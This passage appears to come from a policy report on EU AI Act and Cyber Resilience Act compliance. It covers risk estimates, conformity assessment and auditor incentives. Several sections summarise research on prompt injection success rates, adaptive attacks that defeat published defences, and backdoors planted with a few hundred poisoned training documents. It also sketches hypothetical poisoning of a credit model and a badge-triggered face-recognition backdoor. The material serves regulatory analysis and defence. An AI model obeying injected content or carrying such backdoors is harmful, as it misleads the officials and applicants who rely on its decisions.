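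Suppose that an attempt to mislead the benefit assistant succeeds 1% of the time and that attempts are independent. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The triage company used the same calculation to show that its software was safe enough. Here it shows that a persistent attacker will almost certainly get through if 1% of attempts succeed. Cutting that rate to 0.1% reduces the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts to about 26%, but 3,000 attempts bring it back to 95%.

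Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the office. Repeating the same failed attempt may achieve nothing, and the office can limit how often someone tries. If it blocks an account after five suspicious documents, an attacker with one account has about a 5% chance of success. But an attacker can open more accounts, and one who learns from each attempt does better on the next.

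A successful attack is also easy to copy. With accidents, a 1% failure rate means about three failures in 300 cases, this year and next. But if an attacker succeeds on the hundredth attempt and posts the wording online, and the next 200 people use it, the office has 201 failures instead of three if nobody notices in the meantime.

Risk, as the Act defines it, is therefore hard to estimate. The provider needs the probabilities that someone attacks, that the attack works and that it then harms a person. Testing helps with the second, but past use is weak evidence for the first, because a system that nobody has attacked may not have been worth attacking yet. CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity allows likelihood to be subjective or qualitative, so the provider could write "medium" instead of a percentage. That is more honest than a made-up figure, but it makes an optimistic estimate harder to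 challenge.

### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. With Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they tested models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The result contradicts what many researchers assumed until recently, that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more data.

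The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. If poisoning a model had required a constant share of its training data, poisoning the largest would have taken over 5,000 documents.

Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour, and the experiment does not establish that 250 documents could teach a model to discriminate against certain applicants. It also covered the first, general stage of training. Still, the result should worry the company, which probably bought its language model from someone else and cannot inspect the training data. If the company also trains the assistant further on past applications, a year's files, at five documents each, contain 200,000 documents. If 250 of those were poisoned, a random check of 1% would include two or three of them on average, and the person checking would have to recognise them.

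### Defences that passed fixed tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences, including two against prompt injection that try to keep a model's attention on the user's real request. Attacks from a fixed collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on one of the two defences and 178 on the other.

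*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a similar study by Zhan and colleagues, who bypassed each of the eight defences they examined more than half the time. It adds that such results depend on attackers who know a lot about the model or can probe its decisions closely. An ordinary benefit applicant lacks that knowledge and access, but a criminal group that bought the same assistant might have them.

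Public competitions give a better idea of what outsiders can do.

| Competition | People | Attempts | Successes | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1,800,000 | over 62,000 | 22 |
| 2026 | 464 | over 271,000 | 8,648 | 13 |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which indirect attacks, which come through outside material, worked far better than direct ones. When the aim was a prohibited action, indirect attacks succeeded in 36.8% of sessions, compared with 4.2% for direct attacks. Ten tries with a selected set of attacks brought the success rate close to 100% for most models.

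*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports lower attack success rates from the later competition, between 0.5% and 8.5% depending on the model. An attack counted only if it caused a harmful action and concealed it, so the two competitions are not directly comparable. Participants could also see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually cannot. All 13 models were vulnerable. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need 34 tries for a 95% chance of success against the weakest model and 598 against the strongest. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but even the strongest model does not solve the problem for an office that receives 40,000 applications a year.

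*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for one approach. The researchers built an automated attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds, and they ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups meant to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

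The benefit company could use such a filter to stop the assistant from revealing another applicant's bank details, because the filter can recognise an account number that does not belong to the case. An application sorted into the wrong queue is harder to catch, because "probably ineligible" is a normal answer and the filter cannot tell that it is wrong without assessing the application itself. Fixed fields and separate sorting rules follow the same principle as the filter, since they take the decision away from the part of the system that an attacker can influence.

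These studies also reveal a problem for the standard. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests, and a fixed set of attacks is easy to reproduce. But a provider could pass such a test with only 1% of the attacks succeeding, and still sell a product that fails 95% of the time against an attacker who adapts. Red-team testing is more realistic, but its results depend on the testers' skill and how long they try.

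### What "appropriate" security can mean

According to CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, the law does not require perfect security. The draft states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that it offers no guarantee against every attack. It aims for an appropriate level of resilience, proportionate to the risk and in line with the state of the art. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(5) the same way, because providers cannot anticipate every attack and attackers keep adapting.

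The idea predates the draft. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, an analysis of the bill by Henrik Junklewitz and colleagues that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2023, emphasised that the requirement applies to the whole system, of which the model is one part. It also acknowledged that methods for securing models had limits, and concluded that providers would have to combine ordinary security with AI-specific controls, based on a risk assessment. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 support this advice, since the measures that worked best were outside the model.

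Product standards can account for attackers. European standards for burglar-resistant doors specify the tester's tools and how long the door must hold, which is three minutes in one common class. A provider could likewise state that its assistant withstood 200 hours of attacks by skilled testers who knew what an applicant knows. The comparison is imperfect because a burglar has to stand at each door and may be seen, whereas someone who finds a way past the assistant can use it on every office that bought the product.

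The word "appropriate" in Article 15(5) can also make the duty more demanding. Solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider that cannot secure the model has to reduce what an attacker gains by manipulating it. According to The Record, the NCSC similarly calls prompt injection a "residual risk" that organisations must manage in how they design, build and operate these systems, which might mean limiting what they use them for.

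Spain's data protection authority turned this into a practical rule in February 2026. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), it advises against letting a system combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action affecting individuals without human oversight. The rule comes from data protection law and does not bind a provider under Article 15, but it is easier to apply than the word "appropriate". The benefit assistant cannot avoid untrusted input or sensitive data, because applicants send it letters about their income and health, so a person has to make the decisions. A caseworker who, without opening the files, approves everything in the first queue and refuses everything in the last does not meet that condition, whatever the instructions require.

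Based on evidence from 2025 and 2026, a company could defend an assistant that fills in fixed fields and leaves every refusal to a caseworker who has read the documents, but it would have great difficulty defending one that reads a landlord's letter and refuses the benefit on its own.

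## Installed software and web services: when the Cyber Resilience Act also applies

The draft standard on AI-specific security leaves passwords, updates and servers to other rules. For many products, those rules are in the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It follows the New Legislative Framework, so it also uses essential requirements, conformity assessment and the CE mark.

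Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI system depends partly on how customers receive it. For example, a company might sell two banks a program that scores loan applicants. One bank installs the program on its own computers, while the other uses it only through a web browser and the program runs on the company's servers. Annex III of the AI Act lists credit scoring, so both versions are high-risk and must meet that Act's requirements in full. Only the installed version also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act.

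### The manufacturer's duties in order

The manufacturer starts with a cybersecurity risk assessment. The Commission's guidance on this and other duties, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but authorities will probably follow it. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the manufacturer must measure risks against an appropriate level of security, not against its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. That leaves less room for arguments about cost than Article 9 of the AI Act. If no available measure deals with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

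Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with secure default settings. For example, the credit-scoring company could not ship every copy with the same administrator password.

The manufacturer also draws up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in the product. If a widely used library turns out to have a flaw, the manufacturer can check the list to see whether its product contains that library. The manufacturer must choose components carefully, including free open-source ones, but it is not responsible for each component's own compliance.

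After sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities and keep testing the product. Under the guidance, it must also review whether new threats require new tests, not just repeat the same ones. If a vulnerability is in someone else's component, the manufacturer normally has to tell whoever maintains it.

These duties last for the support period, which must be at least five years unless people will probably use the product for less time. If banks usually keep such a program for eight years, the company should support it for eight. The company must tell buyers the month and year support ends.

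Finally, the manufacturer must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For an exploited vulnerability, the company must send a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within two weeks after a fix. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from the security consultancy Schutzwerk, explains that the 24-hour and 72-hour periods start once the company is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw in its own product. News of a flaw in one of the product's components does not start them, but the company must investigate it without delay.

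The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. It covers products already on the market and continues after support ends. The other duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for listed uses. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are subject only to the reporting duty, unless they are later substantially modified.

This exception could greatly benefit software companies because, under the guidance, a version of a program is placed on the market when the company first offers it, and later downloads of that version do not count as new placements. A credit-scoring program first offered in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2029 without being subject to the full duties. Few companies can leave software unchanged for that long, but ordinary security updates generally do not count as substantial modifications.

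Standards for the CRA are also late. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the Commission requested around 41 standards. As of July 2026, it had cited none of them and expected the last by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the full duties begin.

### Where the product ends and the service begins

The final guidance classifies software by where it runs. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, an app that a user downloads and installs is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, but a web application that people reach only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of a product. In December 2025, before this guidance, Taylor Wessing (2025) treated recruitment software on a cloud platform as a product under the Act. That now looks doubtful if employers use the software only through a browser.

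Many installed programs also depend on distant servers. The Cyber Resilience Act counts remote data processing as part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed the software or had it built to order. Any function counts, even a minor one. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, explains how this works with different kinds of cloud service. Applied to the installed credit-scoring program, the test gives these results:

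| What the installed program connects to | How the Cyber Resilience Act treats it |
|---|---|
| The company's own server, which calculates the score | Part of the product |
| The company's own scoring software on rented cloud machines | The software is part of the product, but the machines are not |
| Another firm's ready-made service for checking addresses | Similar to a component: the company must vet it and limit the risk |
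| A server that collects usage statistics for future versions | Not part of the product, but the company must consider any risk from the connection |

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a server can depend on how customers reach it. Suppose the company gives the first bank a small installed program that sends each loan application to the same server the second bank reaches through a browser. The first bank's program makes the server part of a product. If the first bank switches to the browser, the Act no longer covers the server, although the server's software and the danger to loan applicants haven't changed.

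A bank can also bring the web service partly under the Cyber Resilience Act. A bank that offers customers a loan app for their phones is the manufacturer of that app. If the app needs the company's scoring service to work, the bank must treat the service much like a bought component and protect the app against the service's failures. The bank, not the scoring company, then has the duties under the Act.

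For the two simple versions, the duties compare as follows:

| Duty | Installed program | Browser-only service |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Secure design and component list under the Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | No |
| Security updates for a set support period | Yes, usually at least five years | No set period, but Article 15 applies throughout the lifecycle |
| Report of an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours | Yes | Not under the Cyber Resilience Act |
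| Cyber Resilience Act compliance counts towards Article 15 | Yes, under certain conditions | No |

The web service is not necessarily safer than the installed software. The company can repair the service for every bank at once, without waiting for each bank to install an update, but an attacker who breaks into the company's server may affect loan applicants at every bank that uses it. The law treats the two versions differently because the EU regulates products and services separately.

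The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that other laws already cover such services. The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for many cloud providers, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does so for information technology in finance. These laws mainly regulate how organisations manage their security, so they do not replace requirements for the design of the credit-scoring program. Complying with them also does not by itself establish that the company complies with Article 15 of the AI Act.

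Industry groups complain instead that the laws overlap. The German Banking Industry Committee (2026) sees a significant overlap between DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the final guidance did not resolve a similar overlap with NIS2 for remote data processing. The installed program that relies on the company's server may therefore fall under several security laws.

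### The shortcut from one law to the other

In *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), the European Union laid down how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if three conditions hold:

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements for its design.
- The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities.
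- The declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

In 2026 the European Union added a matching rule to the AI Act, Article 42(3), to make the existing link between the two laws easier to see. A recital states that the relationship between them should not change.

The shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness. A credit-scoring program could withstand every attack and still give low scores to reliable borrowers who have recently moved to the country. The company must therefore show separately that the program scores such borrowers accurately and handles faults such as blurred payslips.

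The company normally follows the AI Act's conformity assessment for both sets of requirements. For credit scoring this means internal control under both laws.

An exception applies to products that the Cyber Resilience Act calls important or critical, whose security matters most to other systems. If the AI Act would allow internal control for such a product but the Cyber Resilience Act requires a notified body or a certificate, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements and internal control applies to everything else. For example, network management software is an important product. If an AI version were also high-risk because it kept critical digital infrastructure running safely, the manufacturer could need a notified body to assess its cybersecurity. For some important products, the manufacturer can avoid using a notified body by fully applying harmonised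 standards, once the Commission has cited them.

A product's core functionality determines whether it counts as important or critical. A password manager is an important product when sold separately, but including one in the credit-scoring program would not by itself make that program an important product.

### Can general security rules cover attacks on a model?

Ordinary security measures help against some attacks on AI. Access controls stop outsiders from changing training data, and limiting repeated applications makes it harder to find inputs that mislead the model. But an attack may not require breaking into the system.

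Suppose fraudsters open 200 accounts at the bank and name the same small employer on each. They borrow €500 per account and repay on time. When the company retrains the program on this data, the model may learn that this employer's staff are safe borrowers. The fraudsters then borrow €20,000 on each account and disappear with €4 million. This is data poisoning, but a check for tampering would not detect it because the bank has stored every record exactly as received. Fraudsters could instead default deliberately to lower the scores of the employer's real staff.

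An adversarial input can look just as ordinary. An applicant might discover that splitting a salary into two monthly payments raises the score. This requires no leaked password and no change to the program's code.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as any flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, which includes weaknesses such as prompt injection. Annex I applies the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities only "where applicable" and on the basis of the risk assessment. Without these qualifications, the ban would keep almost every product that uses a language model off the market, because prompt injection is a known weakness that nobody can fully remove. The manufacturer of an installed benefit assistant, for example, could argue that fixed fields and human checks make the weakness hard to exploit.

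According to recital 77 of the AI Act and recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties alone. These still have some force because the binding text requires security appropriate to the risks. A manufacturer that has recorded poisoning as a serious risk can hardly claim that password rules are enough.

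The condition about the declaration of conformity narrows the gap further, because a company that has ignored data poisoning cannot truthfully declare that it has reached the level of cybersecurity Article 15 requires. If a market surveillance authority finds that the declaration is wrong, the company can no longer rely on the shortcut.

As written, the general requirements can cover attacks on models, but neither the recitals nor Annex I explains how to detect the 200 fraudulent accounts or how many attacks a credit-scoring model should withstand. The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to help with such questions, so a company that takes the shortcut will probably still need it. The shortcut mainly saves the company from proving twice that its passwords, updates and network connections are secure.

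*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act align only partly, which leaves room for uncertainty. Article 42(3) has not removed that uncertainty, because it repeats the conditions without explaining what evidence the declaration needs. The Commission has indicated that it may issue guidance on how the two laws interact.

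### When old encryption becomes unsafe

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind these methods and "have always existed". The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought their switch to post-quantum cryptography forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

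A manufacturer could have assessed one of the affected methods carefully, followed every standard and still sold a product with this flaw. Suppose the credit-scoring program encrypts applicants' income records with such a method. The original security assessment is no longer reliable, even though nobody has changed the program since the bank installed it.

The duties after sale are designed for this situation. A good component list helps the company find every version of its program that uses the affected method. The company can then replace the method and send the banks an update. Under the guidance, this update would generally not require a new conformity assessment, because it reduces risk and doesn't change the program's purpose.

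For now, the company would have to act without knowing exactly what is wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two AI companies will not publish their methods and have not named the affected algorithms. Secrecy makes an attack less likely, but it prevents manufacturers from checking whether their products are vulnerable. The safest response is to move to post-quantum cryptography without waiting for details.

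The Cyber Resilience Act will not require the credit-scoring company to handle vulnerabilities until December 2027, and even then the duty will not cover older products unless they are substantially modified. The company must already report the weakness in its program, but only if it learns that someone is exploiting it. A bank that wants an update for an older program may therefore have to rely on its contract.

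An update also cannot protect records that someone has already copied. A thief who took encrypted loan files in 2025 can keep them until someone publishes a way to decrypt them. The company can reduce this risk only before the theft, by collecting less data and deleting it sooner.

Article 15 requires cybersecurity throughout an AI system's lifecycle, but the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to fix vulnerabilities ends when the support period does. If a bank still uses the program after that, it is doubtful whether the company can still rely on the shortcut. A company that expects banks to use its program for ten years should therefore plan for ten years of security updates.

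## Facial recognition: who checks the provider's work

The companies behind the triage, recruitment, benefit and credit-scoring software assess their own products. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. This group covers emotion recognition, systems that sort people by sensitive traits, and remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Software that unlocks a phone for its owner is excluded because it only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

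Suppose national law allows football clubs to use facial recognition at the gates, and a company sells them a system that compares every spectator with photographs of 100 banned fans. If 20,000 people attend a match and the system wrongly matches 0.1% of them, stewards stop 20 innocent people. If ten banned fans also turn up and the system recognises nine, 20 of its 29 alerts are wrong.

The average can also hide differences between groups. If ten of the 20 false alerts concern the 2,000 spectators with dark skin, their false match rate is 0.5%, nine times the rate for everyone else. Article 43 determines who must check for such differences before the system goes on sale.

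### When the provider may choose its assessor

Under paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control under Annex VI and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications from the Commission.

The provider must go to a notified body if no standards or common specifications exist, if it has applied a standard only in part or not at all, or if it has not applied available common specifications. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

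The choice depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15, and the Commission has not cited any of those yet. If the duties began today, the stadium company would need a notified body. By December 2027 the Commission may have cited only some of the standards, and Article 43 is unclear about that case. The company should assume it needs a notified body until it can follow standards for all the requirements.

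Toy law works in much the same way, but Article 43(2) departs from this model. It prescribes internal control for all other listed uses, whether or not a standard exists, so a recruitment company with no standard to follow still assesses itself.

For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This is generally the national data protection authority or a body with similar independence. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. A public authority has the advantage of not competing for the provider's business, but it may later have to investigate a system it approved.

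This rule applies only if the provider uses Annex VII. A company that has fully applied the standards can choose internal control instead, even for a police system, so officers could start using the system without any outside assessment.

| System | Provider has fully applied the standards | Standards are missing or only partly applied |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for a football club | Internal control or notified body | Notified body |
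| Facial recognition for the police | Internal control or market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority |
| Recruitment, triage, benefits or credit scoring | Internal control | Internal control |

### What the provider checks under internal control

Internal control has three steps, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the essential requirements. Finally, it checks that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

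At the stadium company, an employee might confirm that the firm has a procedure for testing, read the report that gives the false match rate as 0.1%, and ask the engineers whether they ran the tests it describes. Annex VI does not require this employee to be independent of the engineers or to repeat any test. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI also requires only one assessment of the quality system, with no audits afterwards.

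### What a notified body checks

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider first applies to a notified body of its choice. It submits its quality system documents and technical file, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The notified body decides whether the quality system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.

The notified body then examines the technical file. Where relevant, it gets full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data. It may ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, if the stadium company photographed all its test subjects in daylight, the notified body might film volunteers under floodlights in the rain.

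Access to the model itself is harder to get. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance and then make a reasoned request. The restriction protects trade secrets, and it does little harm when the body wants to know how often the system confuses two faces, because it can measure that without access to the model. But ordinary tests could miss a backdoor that makes the system ignore anyone who wears a particular badge.

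If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails, the notified body must explain why in detail. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance. The notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. The provider must open its premises for these audits.

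### The case for and against self-assessment

Internal control is cheaper and faster than outside assessment. A small company with one recruitment tool does not have to pay an assessor or wait for an appointment. The provider also knows its system best, including where the data came from and which faults its engineers have struggled with. An outsider would need weeks to learn this and might still miss something.

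According to recital 125 of the Act, the EU also limited outside assessment, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers' experience is in product safety and many listed uses carry risks of a different kind.

Supporters of internal control can also point to enforcement after sale. Market surveillance authorities can demand documents and order a recall. Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower figure.

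Fines deter less when violations are less likely to be detected. Suppose a company saves €2 million by skipping tests, and authorities detect one such case in ten. The expected loss from a €15 million fine is then only €1.5 million, so the company comes out ahead unless it also fears a recall or lost customers. Harm is harder to detect in recruitment than in facial recognition, because a rejected job applicant may never notice it, while a wrongly stopped football fan may complain. Checks by authorities after a system is on the market are therefore a weaker substitute for outside assessment in recruitment, although of the two uses only facial recognition may need assessment by a notified body.

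The main objection to internal control is the conflict of interest, since the person who assesses the system works for the company that wants to sell it. This matters most where the law leaves room for judgment, as Article 9 does on acceptable risk. Even an honest employee who finds a borderline result will be under pressure to let it pass.

Critics also object that the public cannot check the result. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is, but Annex VI does not require the provider to publish the tests behind that figure. A fan whom stewards have stopped three times cannot find out how many people with dark skin took part in those tests. Using a notified body would not solve this, because under Annex VII it sends its conclusions to the provider and has no duty to publish its test results.

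Under Article 43(6), the Commission can later extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other listed uses. It must consider how effective internal control has been at preventing harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The effectiveness of internal control will be hard to judge if most test results stay in the providers' files.

### The implant maker that passed its audits

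The argument for notified bodies depends on outside assessors finding what manufacturers overlook or hide. The best-known European counterexample is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants used by many thousands of women. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had filled implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

PIP appointed its own notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality system. The procedure for such implants also included periodic surveillance of the manufacturer and an examination of the implants' design. None of this certified the silicone in any particular implant. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. In those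 years it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court considered regular announced visits sufficient as long as nothing suggested improper production.

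Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical-device directive required. The EU court answered that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it did have to be alert, and if evidence indicated that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

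Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) adds that, according to the ruling, notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices, but national law decides whether those people can claim compensation from the bodies. National courts had disagreed on this. Pharma Intelligence's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017) reports that women with PIP implants had won cases in some of these courts by the time of the ruling.

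The weakness that PIP exploited could recur with AI. An assessor that comes only by appointment sees what the manufacturer has prepared, so the stadium company could submit a carefully tuned model for assessment and then install a cheaper one at the gates. However, a single fraud cannot show how often notified bodies approve bad products, and PIP set out to deceive its assessor, which most AI providers will not do.

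Annex VII gives an assessor some better tools against this. It grants access to the data and requires the notified body to run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. But it is weaker on inspections, because it mentions only periodic audits and access to the premises, whereas the old medical-device directive expressly allowed unannounced visits.

A notified body can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved model and compare it with the copy at the stadium, which is much simpler than cutting open an implant. But TÜV Rheinland also had powers that it did not use. The Court's reasoning about alertness would probably apply to AI assessors too, but it would help only once there was evidence of a problem.

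### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The evidence is better on how the choice of auditor affects the result. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

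The system had formal safeguards. An audit team could handle at most 15 factories a year and had to be recertified every two years, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. Even so, an audit often cost less than taking and analysing the samples would have, which suggests that some auditors did not take all of them.

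The researchers studied 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings under the new system, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old system so that the researchers could compare the two.

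| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat readings that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |
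| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Under the old system, suspiciously many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The difference held within audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so the incentives had changed how auditors reported, not just which auditors were selected.

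The factories also responded, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories, which had the most reason to fear the regulator's penalties, made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They suspect that the changes depend on one another. If no one repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee without doing better work, and an auditor who still needed the factory's business next year would have a reason to be lenient.

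The 29% figure does not apply to AI. Gujarat's auditors sold reports for a few hundred dollars in a market where everyone expected them to be unreliable, while a notified body has to prove its competence and could lose a valuable designation. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. But the conflict of interest is the same, because under Annex VII the provider normally chooses and pays its assessor. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies with contracts of this kind.

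Repeat checks would also work well for facial recognition. A second team that runs the same photographs through the same model should get the same false match rate, whereas two smoke samples taken ten days apart may differ even if both are accurate. Repeat checks would work less well for recruitment software, because two honest assessors may disagree about whether an employer has good reason to mark down career gaps. A difference between their reports would therefore not prove that either was lenient.

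In 2026 the European Union adopted part of the Gujarat approach for a limited group of systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model and those built into very large online platforms. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the work is inadequate.

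The provider still pays the notified body directly, but this matters less once the provider can no longer switch to another body, provided the fee does not depend on the outcome. The new rules do not require anyone to repeat a random share of the tests. Without repeat tests, the Commission may find it hard to tell a careful notified body from a lenient one. The stadium company would fall under this arrangement if it had built its system on its own general-purpose model, but it would normally choose its own assessor if it had bought the model from someone else.

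### How many assessors there are

A notified body may assess systems under the AI Act only if a member state has designated it for that kind of work. In early 2026, apparently no bodies had been designated, and it is unclear how many have been since. DATUREX's *Art. 35 AI Act* reproduces the rule that the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and their permitted activities. A provider should check that list before signing a contract.

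The British certification company BSI advertises accredited assessment of high-risk biometric systems on its page *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*. Accreditation confirms that an assessor is competent, and Jacobs and colleagues describe it as the preferred way to qualify as a notified body. But a national authority must still designate the assessor.

The 2026 amending regulation is meant to speed this up. An assessor that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can submit a single application and go through one assessment, if the product law provides for this. An assessor already designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act and can reuse the documents and certificates from its earlier designations.

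Notified bodies under the product laws may also assess high-risk AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if the authorities have already checked them against certain requirements, including independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

Most of this does little for the stadium company. Its system is not part of a medical device or a toy, so an assessor of medical devices cannot use the temporary permission to certify it. That assessor could reuse its old documents when applying, but would still need a designation for biometrics. The EU has made the transition easiest for systems built into products. The duties for those systems start in August 2028, eight months after those for biometric systems.

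The amending regulation also added Annex XIV, a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. One set of codes covers the product laws, another the three kinds of biometric system, and a third the technology. The stadium system would come under AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. A system that recognises people by their voices would share the first code but need AIH 0202, for signals and audio, so an assessor with experience only of voice recognition could not simply start assessing facial recognition.

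The codes should prevent a general-purpose certifier from approving technology it does not understand. They also divide a small supply of assessors into smaller groups. A country might have three notified bodies for AI and none with the right pair of codes. A provider may, however, use a body in another member state.

Late standards make the shortage worse because the stadium company cannot assess its own system without them. If the standards are still incomplete on 2 December 2027 and no notified body has the right codes, the company cannot lawfully put a new facial recognition system on the market for football clubs. A recruitment company can assess its own tool and start selling it that day, even if the standards are incomplete.

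## Medical imaging software: certifying a system that changes after sale

A company that sells software for diagnosing patients usually needs an outside assessor, even if it follows every harmonised standard. The EU has required such assessments for many medical devices since the 1990s, so medicine has the longest experience of applying product safety law to AI.

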